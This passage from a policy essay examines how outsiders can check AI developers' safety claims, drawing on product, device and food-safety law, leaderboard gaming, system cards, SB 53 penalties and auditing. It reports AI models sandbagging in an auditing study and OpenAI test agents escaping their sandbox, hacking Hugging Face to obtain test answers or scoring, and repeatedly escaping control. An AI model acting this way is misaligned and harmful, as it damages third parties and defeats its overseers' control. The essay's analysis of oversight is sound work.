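Outsiders cannot always separate the effects of these choices. In December 2024, OpenAI said that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different set of questions. The public model was also a different version from the one OpenAI had tested, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much each difference contributed to the gap.

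*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation. It argues that auditors should be able to define their own measures instead of only checking the company's. But any outsider who has to judge a developer's own test needs at least the following.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Claim | The hazard, the kind of attacker or user, and why this test is relevant to them |
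| Benchmark | Its version, any questions left out, and whether the model may have seen them in training |
| Specimen | The exact model version, prompts and tools, and every difference from the product on sale |
| Safeguards | Which ones were on, and the result with them off if an attacker could remove them |
| Elicitation | The token limit, staff time and extra training, compared with the effort behind advertised scores |
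| Tries | The number of attempts at each task and how the tester combined the results |
| Grader | Who or what graded the answers, the instructions, and how often human experts agreed |
| Changes | The date of the protocol and pass mark, and every change after the first result |

The developer can limit access to the sensitive items, such as questions about weapons, to a regulator or an auditor. The list of differences between the specimen and the product is usually less sensitive, and it would have exposed the problem with Celotex's wall.

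The protocol should also give an estimate of *q*, the share of unsafe products that pass. The tester can estimate it by including specimens known to be unsafe. For a hip implant, the tester could include a design that has already failed in patients and check whether the simulator produces the same damage.

The UK AI Security Institute tried something similar with AI in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained some models to hide their abilities, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Training the models on a correct example of the task brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too.

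## Deciding which results to report

A firm can design a good test, run it several times and report only the best result. An outsider who doesn't know about the failed runs will not notice that they are missing.

### The best of five

Suppose an unsafe product has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck. The firm makes five versions, all equally unsafe, tests each one independently and reports the best result. The chance that all five fail is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance of a reported pass is about 41%. With ten versions, it would be about 65%.

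If the firm must register its protocol in advance, naming the version and the run that will count, the chance goes back to 10%. The firm could instead register a plan to test five versions and take the best, which is legitimate if the regulator makes the pass mark stricter to compensate. An unsafe version must then have only about a 2.1% chance of passing a single run for the overall chance to be 10%.

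Reporting every run changes what the reader can conclude, although it does not make a lucky pass less likely. In the earlier example, a regulator knows that 60% of products are safe and wants to be 80% confident before approving one. If a safe product passes 90% of the time, a pass in a single run should make the regulator 93% confident that the product is safe. If the pass is the best of five runs, the correct figure is 79%, just short of the requirement, but a regulator who doesn't know about the other runs will still believe 93%. A regulator who sees one pass and four failures should be about 0.2% confident. The five-run figures assume that the five versions are either all safe or all unsafe.

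Real runs are rarely independent. Five versions of an AI model usually share most of their training, and the developer may ask them all the same questions. In a simple model, a common cause makes all five runs come out alike half the time, and the runs are independent the other half, which gives a correlation of 0.5. The chance of a reported pass is then halfway between 10% and 41%, or about 25%.

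| What the firm does | Unsafe product passes | Safe product passes |
|---|---|---|
| One registered run | 10% | 90% |
| Best of five, independent runs | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| Best of five, correlation 0.5 | 25% | 95% |
| Best of five, correlation 0.9 | 13% | 91% |
| Five registered independent runs, at least three must pass | 0.9% | 99.1% |

When runs are correlated, a developer is less likely to get a lucky pass by repeating the test, but a complete set of passes is also weaker evidence of safety. If the runs are independent, an unsafe product passes all five once in 100,000 times. With a correlation of 0.5, it passes all five about 5% of the time. A developer that reports five passes should therefore say how much the runs had in common.

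Registration works only if somebody can find out about runs the firm did not register. That is difficult with AI because a developer can run a benchmark overnight without anyone outside the company knowing.

### Food ingredients that nobody has to report

US food law lets a company withhold its whole safety judgement, not just the results of failed runs. Since 1958 a manufacturer has needed FDA approval before selling a new food additive. But the legal definition of an additive, quoted in *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023), excludes any substance "generally recognized, among experts qualified by scientific training and experience" as safe for its intended use. A company may decide for itself that its ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) and sell it without telling FDA.

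Legislators had in mind ingredients such as salt, pepper, sugar and vinegar, according to *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?*, a proposal for reforming food safety review. For about a decade, manufacturers routinely asked FDA for an opinion. The agency and an expert committee reviewed only slightly more than 400 substances, and FDA eventually gave up. It now invites companies to send a notice with their reasoning. A company that gets difficult questions can ask FDA to stop evaluating its notice, which does not by itself prevent the company from selling the ingredient.

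An *Erratum* (2013) in *Environmental Health Perspectives* reprints a chart showing who had cleared the 4,646 substances allowed in food as "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) as of January 2011. The flavor industry's expert panel had cleared 2,702, manufacturers had cleared 1,000 on their own, and the FDA had cleared 944. The figure for manufacturers must be an estimate, because nobody has a full list of the ingredients that companies cleared in private.

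Neltner and colleagues (2013, *JAMA Internal Medicine*) examined who made these judgements in 451 notices that companies voluntarily sent to FDA between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer judged the ingredient safe in 22.4% of cases, an employee of a consulting firm selected by the manufacturer did so in 13.3%, and an expert panel selected by the manufacturer or its consultant did so in the remaining 64.3%. No independent third party picked any of the panels. One person sat on 128 of the 290 panels, and 225 panels included at least one of the ten most frequent members.

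The study shows that the people making the judgements had financial ties to the manufacturers, but it doesn't show that their judgements were wrong. Its sample also contains only notices that companies chose to send. It would be surprising if the judgements that FDA never saw were more independent. *Out of balance*, a later paper by two of the same researchers, reported that the conflicts of interest persisted.

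FDA (2026) proposed on August 11 to make the notices compulsory, with comments due by December 9. The proposal would not require approval. Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* explains that companies could keep selling a substance while FDA reviewed the notice, and could at first report existing ingredients without the supporting safety data. A company that sent no notice could still sell its ingredient but might face more scrutiny, according to Kelley Drye's *FDA’s Proposed GRAS Rule*. If adopted as proposed, the rule would take effect 60 days after publication, and companies would have another 18 months to comply (Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?*). Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* notes that some lawyers doubt FDA has the authority to require notices.

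Even this modest change would help with selective reporting. FDA's existing rules require a company that sends a full notice to certify that the notice includes the unfavorable information the company knows of as well as the favorable. A company with unfavorable results can avoid that certification by not sending a notice.

The maker of a medical device that needs 510(k) clearance must disclose much more. Before the device is sold, the maker sends FDA the test reports and a statement that it has omitted no material fact. It must also provide either a public summary or a promise to supply safety information to anyone who asks in writing. The summary names the predicate, compares the two devices and briefly discusses the tests that the maker submitted or relied on. A surgeon can learn from it that a hip implant passed a wear test, but usually not how many specimens the maker tested or whether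 an earlier design failed.

### Twenty-seven private versions

The best-known dispute about selective reporting in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard where Meta advertised the score of its experimental Llama 4 model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied data covering 2 million comparisons and 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some developers had privately tested many unreleased versions and were free to publish only one score. From January to March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta (43 including the separate vision leaderboard), 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

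Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied that the difference between the identical copies was statistical noise because their margins of error overlapped. That is true, but a developer who submits many versions and keeps the best score benefits from this noise. The best of 27 equally good entries will score, on average, about two standard errors too high. If the margins of roughly 20 points in Cohere's experiment are the usual 95% intervals, the best entry would gain about 20 points from luck alone.

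Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. The two figures are compatible, because more votes mean smaller margins. Singh and colleagues had suggested a much larger effect based on a simulation, but they describe it inconsistently. In one place they say ten versions add about 100 points, and in another they say 20 versions add about 50. Arena objects in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the size of the gain depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed.

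The same document also notes that some versions of a model really are better than others, and that benchmarks are partly meant to find the best one. A developer who tests 27 versions and releases the best has probably given its users a better model. The published score is misleading only to the extent that luck raised it, or if the developer then releases a different version.

Arena says that luck soon disappears from its scores because people keep voting after the release. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. Developers' safety tests usually have no such correction, because the developer runs them before release and publishes the result in a fixed document. Developers can correct for luck by choosing the version with one set of questions and then testing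 it again with another. In the example of the five unsafe versions, 41% of firms would pass the first test by luck, but only about 4% of all firms would also pass an independent retest.

The two sides also disagreed about secrecy. Arena said it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could test privately if there was capacity, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models before release since January 2025. The programmer Simon Willison, disappointed by Arena's first response, objected that it skipped the main issue, which was that vendors could test dozens of models and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer may test at once.

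### How much AI developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on whether they disclose 100 items of information, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their models on the economy. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

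Part of the fall may come from changes in the index. The researchers substantially revised the indicators and added companies that had not taken part before. But they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. Most companies published evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, though often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

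No published study appears to have scored the transparency reports that SB 53 requires. The law does not prescribe a standard, as a California Assembly analysis of the bill pointed out, so anyone scoring the reports would first have to choose one. One candidate is the method in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which calculates how completely a benchmark's documentation fills 28 fields.

The nearest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and the experts chose their own weights. For information sharing, they gave Anthropic a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+, and the other five companies some form of D. No company got above a C+ for risk assessment, so the panel judged the leading companies somewhat better at sharing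 information than at testing.

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety test results for 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021. It found results for 31 models, or 3.6%, and only nine of those had published results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests without publishing the results.

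Developers can also report selectively about their own rules. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of companies' safety frameworks with the companies' own accounts of what had changed. Those accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% if mentioning the general subject of a change counts as identifying it. Of the changes that Zhu traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. The companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

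The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because an AI model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently. The pattern still matters for SB 53, which requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework but not to list every commitment it has altered. Zhu proposes requiring such a list. Anthropic already comes close to providing one, since it has published marked-up copies of its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 2.2 onward. xAI had published no account of its revisions.

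### Reading a system card

In a system card, or model report, a developer describes a new model and its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on October 7, has separate pages on jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), prompt injection, conversations about mental health, and whether a model admits that its search tool is broken. Readers can see from the contents which hazards OpenAI reports on, but they can't tell from any developer's list of reported tests whether the developer ran others and left them out.

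The best evidence on the detail behind the scores concerns slightly older cards. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the chemical and biological tests in three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and Righetti had helped to write. They chose the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available.

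The o3 report gives the format of its virology questions, which had a single correct answer, and a score for human experts. It gives 59% for both o3 and an older model, o1, which suggests that o3 was no better at this dangerous skill. But the report has no labelled margin of error for these scores, so readers cannot tell how much they might vary if OpenAI ran the test again. It also does not fully describe how OpenAI tried to get the best performance from the models, so readers cannot judge how thorough that effort was.

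The test was an early, easier form of the Virology Capabilities Test. The test's creators later found that o1 scored about nine points below o3 on the harder form, in which the model must identify every correct answer. The easier format had probably hidden the difference. The creators published their recommended method after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but it could have warned readers that the format might matter. OpenAI clearly explained a change of format for another test.

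The Gemini report gave margins of error but compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the other three. One comparison was imperfect because the humans had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, readers who saw only Google's figures could tell that Gemini had improved but not that it could match an expert.

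None of the three reports included a sample question or a precise description of the result that would have proved its conclusion wrong. Without that description, a reader cannot rule out that the developer decided what the scores meant after seeing them.

The STREAM checklist covers the number of runs and whether the developer registered its conditions in advance, but not how many other versions the developer tested or whether it abandoned any tests. A developer could therefore satisfy every item and still report only the best of five results.

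Outside testers sometimes publish details that help readers interpret the results. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, disclosed that it had examined two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the filters for biological content switched off. Readers therefore know that the high scores apply to the model without those filters. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only vaguely and say little about their methods.

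### What a developer may reasonably keep secret

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this information. A model may train on published questions, which makes its later scores meaningless. A transcript of a model solving a problem with growing a virus could help someone with the same problem. A full account of the elicitation might reveal training methods to competitors or show attackers how to get around the safeguards.

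Few of these reasons apply to the number of runs. A developer can disclose that it tested five versions and that three failed, while keeping every test question secret. Reed and colleagues point out that it can often publish a sample question too, with the dangerous part blacked out. SB 53 requires a developer to justify what it redacts from its report, but that duty does not cover runs the developer never wrote down.

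*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) lets a developer omit genuinely dangerous details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party publishes a statement about them. Such private disclosure can be useful. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found several ways around the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

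An outside evaluator needs some control over what it may publish, or the firm can select among the evaluator's findings as it can among its own. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends giving the developer a limited time to point out factual errors and a narrow right to redact, while the evaluator keeps control of the text. METR came close to this arrangement in its *Frontier Risk Report*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it non-public information without requiring approval of what it wrote. However, the report omits some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers cannot always tell where.

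Full disclosure to a regulator, with a summary for the public, is probably the best general arrangement. The FDA already uses something similar for devices. The arrangement depends on officials having the time and skill to read what they receive. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that sets guidelines for the AI industry, also warns that private disclosure alone cannot create public trust.

A numbered public register of tests would make the summary easier to trust. Before each test, the developer would enter the date, the hazard being tested for and a cryptographic hash of the protocol, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The protocol would stay secret, but a regulator could later check that it matched the code. After the test, the developer would mark the entry as passed, failed or abandoned. The regulator would also need access to the developer's computing logs to catch tests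 missing from the register.

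## Signing the certificate: liability and penalties

Once a firm has its test results, it can certify that the product complies. Nobody outside the firm checks most certificates before the sale, so a firm driven purely by profit will be careful only if a false certificate could cost it more than an honest test.

### What a false certificate costs

The Consumer Product Safety Act prohibits a firm from issuing a certificate if, using due care, it would have reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. CPSC can seek up to $120,000 for each knowing violation and up to $17.15 million for a related series of violations. "Knowing" includes what a reasonable person taking due care would have found out, so an importer that never opened its supplier's test report may still be liable. The caps rise with inflation every five years, and the next increase applies to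 violations after January 1, 2027.

The larger cap is about half of what Fisher-Price's inclined sleepers brought in worldwide in 2017. A recall or a refused shipment can easily cost a firm more than the cap. For some people, prison is the greater threat. A knowing and willful violation is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years, and the directors, officers and agents who took part can be prosecuted as well as the company.

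Prosecutors rarely use this power. The act dates from 1972, but no individual was convicted of failing to report a defect under it until November 2023, when a jury convicted Simon Chu and Charley Loh. They ran US companies that sold dehumidifiers made by Gree, a Chinese manufacturer. The machines could overheat and catch fire, and the Justice Department linked them to more than 450 fires. In 2016 Gree had agreed to pay a $15.45 million civil penalty. CPSC staff alleged that it had hidden the defect, misled the agency, and sold dehumidifiers carrying UL's safety mark while knowing that they did not meet UL's flammability standard. The Gree companies accepted a $91 million criminal settlement in 2021, and in June 2025 a judge sentenced Chu to 38 months in prison and Loh to 40. The convictions were not for false certification, but a firm that certifies a product it knows to be dangerous will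 often have broken both the certification and the reporting rules.

For medical devices, Congress set the basic civil penalty at $15,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, before adjustment for inflation. FDA can also ask a court to seize devices or stop production, and it can withdraw an approval.

### Whether a pass protects the firm from injured users

Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, complying with a federal safety rule does not relieve anyone of liability under state law. An e-bike maker whose brakes pass the federal test can still lose a lawsuit over the brakes. However, a jury may consider the pass as evidence that the design was reasonable, and a few states, including Texas, presume that a product meeting a mandatory federal standard is not defective unless the injured person proves otherwise. The act also lets people sue in federal court over injuries caused by a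 knowing violation of a safety rule.

Courts have reached two different results on whether patients can sue medical device makers under state law. Both rest on the same sentence of federal law, which bars states from imposing device requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr sued over a pacemaker that failed three years after her surgery. FDA had let Medtronic sell it through 510(k) clearance. The Supreme Court allowed her suit because clearance had only compared the pacemaker with older devices and had not required any particular design. The Court noted that FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 hours on a premarket approval.

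Charles Riegel was injured when a balloon catheter with full premarket approval from FDA burst in his artery. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled against him 8–1. It reasoned that the maker could not change an approved design without FDA's permission, and that a jury verdict against the design would in effect have imposed a requirement different from FDA's. Patients can still sue if the maker departed from what FDA approved.

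The majority argued that a jury sees only the patient a device hurt, while FDA also weighs the patients it helped. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, thought Congress had never meant to take away injured patients' remedies. There is also a practical argument for her side, since FDA approves a device on the evidence available before wide use, and lawsuits often bring out what happened afterwards. But the two rulings at least protect a maker only if an official has examined its product closely.

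DePuy's ASR XL metal hip, which FDA had cleared through the 510(k) route, had no such protection. In 2013 the company agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle the claims of roughly 8,000 US patients, more than 140 times the present cap on penalties for a related series of consumer product violations. Lawsuits can matter far more than fines when a product injures many identifiable people.

An injured person usually cannot sue over a lie to the regulator. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients said a consultant had misled FDA to get bone screws cleared. The Supreme Court held that punishing fraud on the agency was the agency's responsibility.

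Under the AI laws described above, no regulator approves a general-purpose model before release, so a developer lacks the kind of approval that protected Medtronic in *Riegel*. The duties in SB 53 also add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies. A developer could cite compliance with its framework as evidence of care. An injured user could cite a violation, since courts often admit a company's internal rules as evidence without treating them as the legal standard.

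The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A court must presume that a product was defective if the injured person shows that it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A manufacturer whose product met the requirement does not get a presumption that the product was free of defects.

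The threat of a lawsuit deters a firm less when the possible harm exceeds what the firm could pay. A company worth $500 billion has no more to lose from causing $5 trillion of damage than from causing $500 billion. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private suit against five AI developers, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

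### Penalties in the AI laws

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, part of SB 53, allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited misleading statement, or failing to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The section mentions only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk apparently breaks the law without facing a penalty under this section. The act does not require any named executive to vouch for the framework.

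The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits, and excused statements made reasonably and in good faith.

New York and Illinois both raise the maximum penalty to $3 million for violations after the first. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois act. Attorney General Kwame Raoul said at the signing that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

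| Law | Who seeks or imposes the penalty | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer product rules | CPSC, with the Justice Department in court | $120,000 per violation; $17.15 million for a related series |
| US medical device rules | FDA | $15,000 per violation; $1 million per proceeding, before inflation |
| EU consumer product and device rules | National authorities | Each member state decides |
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
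| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | The same for most breaches; 1% or €7.5 million for misleading an authority or notified body |

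Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion. That is about $95,000 a minute, so the company takes in SB 53's maximum penalty in roughly ten minutes. An EU fine of 3% of the same figure would be $1.5 billion, or eleven days' revenue. The actual fine would probably be smaller, because the EU act uses the previous financial year's revenue and OpenAI has been growing.

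The ten-minute comparison uses revenue rather than profit and counts only one violation, though a developer can commit several. SB 53 does not specify how to count them. If a promised safeguard is missing for 90 days, a court might find one violation or 90. The penalty for 90 would be up to $90 million, or about 16 hours' revenue. A court order to stop a line of testing could cost the company far more, as could losing customers, staff or government contracts after a public finding that it had broken its safety promises.

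Even so, the penalty alone is a weak deterrent. Suppose skipping a promised test lets a company of this size release a model a week early, which adds 1% to that week's revenue, or about $9.6 million. If the state has a one-in-four chance of proving a single violation and winning the maximum penalty, the expected penalty is $250,000. It would exceed the extra revenue only if the state had the same chance of proving at least 39 violations.

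### The reward for a vague framework

Two hypothetical developers each test a model's biological abilities with 100 volunteers. One had promised in its framework to use 150, and the other had promised "appropriate evaluations". Only the first has clearly broken SB 53, although both did the same work. The penalties therefore give company lawyers a reason to keep specific numbers out of frameworks.

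California's SB 53 requires a framework to cover ten subjects, and a developer that publishes one with a subject missing can face a penalty. But a sentence on each subject may be enough. New York and the EU Code demand more, so a company that sells in all three places may find it simplest to write one fairly specific text.

Companies also have a reason to make specific promises if customers and researchers care enough to read and compare their frameworks. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that transparency alone is insufficient.

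The ban on materially misleading statements stops a developer from describing a weak test as a strong one, but it might also encourage silence. In a discussion under tlevin's *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* (2025), a commenter argued that companies would now avoid talking about catastrophic risk, since saying nothing is safer than saying something the state might call misleading. Someone replied that the law forces developers to publish frameworks and risk summaries, so they cannot stay silent altogether. The commenter answered that this requirement doesn't cover interviews and blog posts. Both are right, but the required documents matter more for judging a test. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should also reassure an honest executive.

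The frameworks companies have rewritten since January 2026 don't show how strong the incentive is. Anthropic's February revision loosened some commitments, as one would expect given the incentive, but the company gave competition as its reason. Google's September revision, however, was stricter. Zhu's comparison of successive frameworks doesn't separate the effect of the law from that of commercial pressure.

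A company that has a separate compliance document, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, could put its modest promises there and its ambitious ones in its older safety policy, then argue that the state can enforce only the compliance document. A court might not accept this argument, because the act, as AGORA reproduces it, defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and the older policy could well fit that definition.

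### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 depended on an ambiguous sentence. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, says this was the first launch OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, though the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke its own Preparedness Framework by releasing a model with High cyber capability without the special safeguards the framework requires for such models. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026) reports the allegation in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

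OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone over long periods. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant. Its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in the model, but OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on proxies. Midas replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

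The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and nobody has announced a finding that OpenAI broke the law. If OpenAI's reading is reasonable, the ambiguity would probably protect both its conduct and, under the good-faith exception, its statement that it complied. Tyler Johnston, who founded Midas, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

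The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models attacked another company. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, quoted several critics who thought the models had reached the framework's Critical level, at which OpenAI had pledged to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed, but admitted that the framework's wording left room for dispute, because it refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the attack may not have used the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer the question directly at the time and promised a technical report. The models had also worked alone for days, which looks like long-range autonomy, but this does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, had the same ability in February.

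### California v. OpenAI

OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It ran them without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models escaped by exploiting a software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. A letter from 15 other state attorneys general, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), cites Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 separate attacker actions.

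Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI realized that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, while METR, which investigated later, thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in an August 26 report that its models had bypassed the isolation controls and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. It said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

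California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that hundreds of agents took part for about two and a half days, and that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public with assurances about robust monitoring and secure test environments.

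The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the filing. Bonta accuses it of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

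OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. His first point has some support, since METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or on prompts to restrain them (CyberScoop, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Even if the problem is common, that would not excuse a company that had promised more than it did.

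The state relies on two old kinds of law. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state act against something that interferes with rights shared by a whole community, such as a polluted river. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, pay restitution and surrender any profits from the violations. He also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

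If a court counted each of 80 losses of control once against each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. But California courts can also count each misleading communication, so a low maximum per violation can still produce a large total if a company repeats a misleading claim often enough. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, they counted Johnson & Johnson's communications this way under this law and the state's false advertising law, and an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties in 2022.

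### Why the state did not lead with SB 53

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. SB 53 could still be part of the case, because a business practice that breaks another statute can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. But California led with general laws even though the case is about AI agents escaping control and SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, had taken effect ten months earlier.

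SB 53's penalty section explains part of this, because it provides for a civil penalty but not for an order to change how a company tests its models or to give up profits. The state must also show that the company breached a specific duty, such as a promise in its framework, and OpenAI has already argued once that its framework was ambiguous. Under the older laws, Bonta can argue that the testing was unfair or dangerous whatever the framework said. It is much less certain that a nuisance claim can apply to a private company's computer experiments, and OpenAI will probably contest it.

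OpenAI might also argue that the legislature addressed these risks in SB 53 and intended to impose no other duties. California courts do not allow an unfair competition claim against conduct that another law specifically permits. But SB 53 does not permit careless testing, and its provision preserving other duties suggests that the legislature did not intend the law to be exclusive.

Others are also invoking consumer protection and unfair competition laws against AI companies. The 15 attorneys general wrote in August that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, and demanded that it stop such tests until it could show it could control them. Four days before Bonta sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits brought an unfair competition suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private plaintiffs cannot collect SB 53's penalty.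 They can ask for an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, but only if they have lost money or property themselves, which may be hard for an advocacy group to prove.

SB 53 could still matter in such cases because it makes developers publish promises that the state can compare with what they did. A false promise about monitoring could violate the Unfair Competition Law as well as SB 53. This makes published frameworks more useful to a prosecutor than you would expect from SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty, but it also gives developers another reason to keep those frameworks vague.

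## Choosing and paying an independent auditor

Lawsuits usually come after the harm, but an independent auditor might find a false claim before the product reaches anyone. An independent auditor is an outside person or firm that checks a company's claims or conduct against stated criteria. In most markets, the company chooses and pays the auditor and can switch to a less strict one the next year, which gives the auditor a commercial reason to be lenient.

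Usually nobody can tell how lenient auditors are, because nobody else has measured the same thing. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements, then changed the auditors' incentives to test the effect.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the wastewater and the boiler smoke, and reports the readings to the state's pollution control board. Until the reform, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

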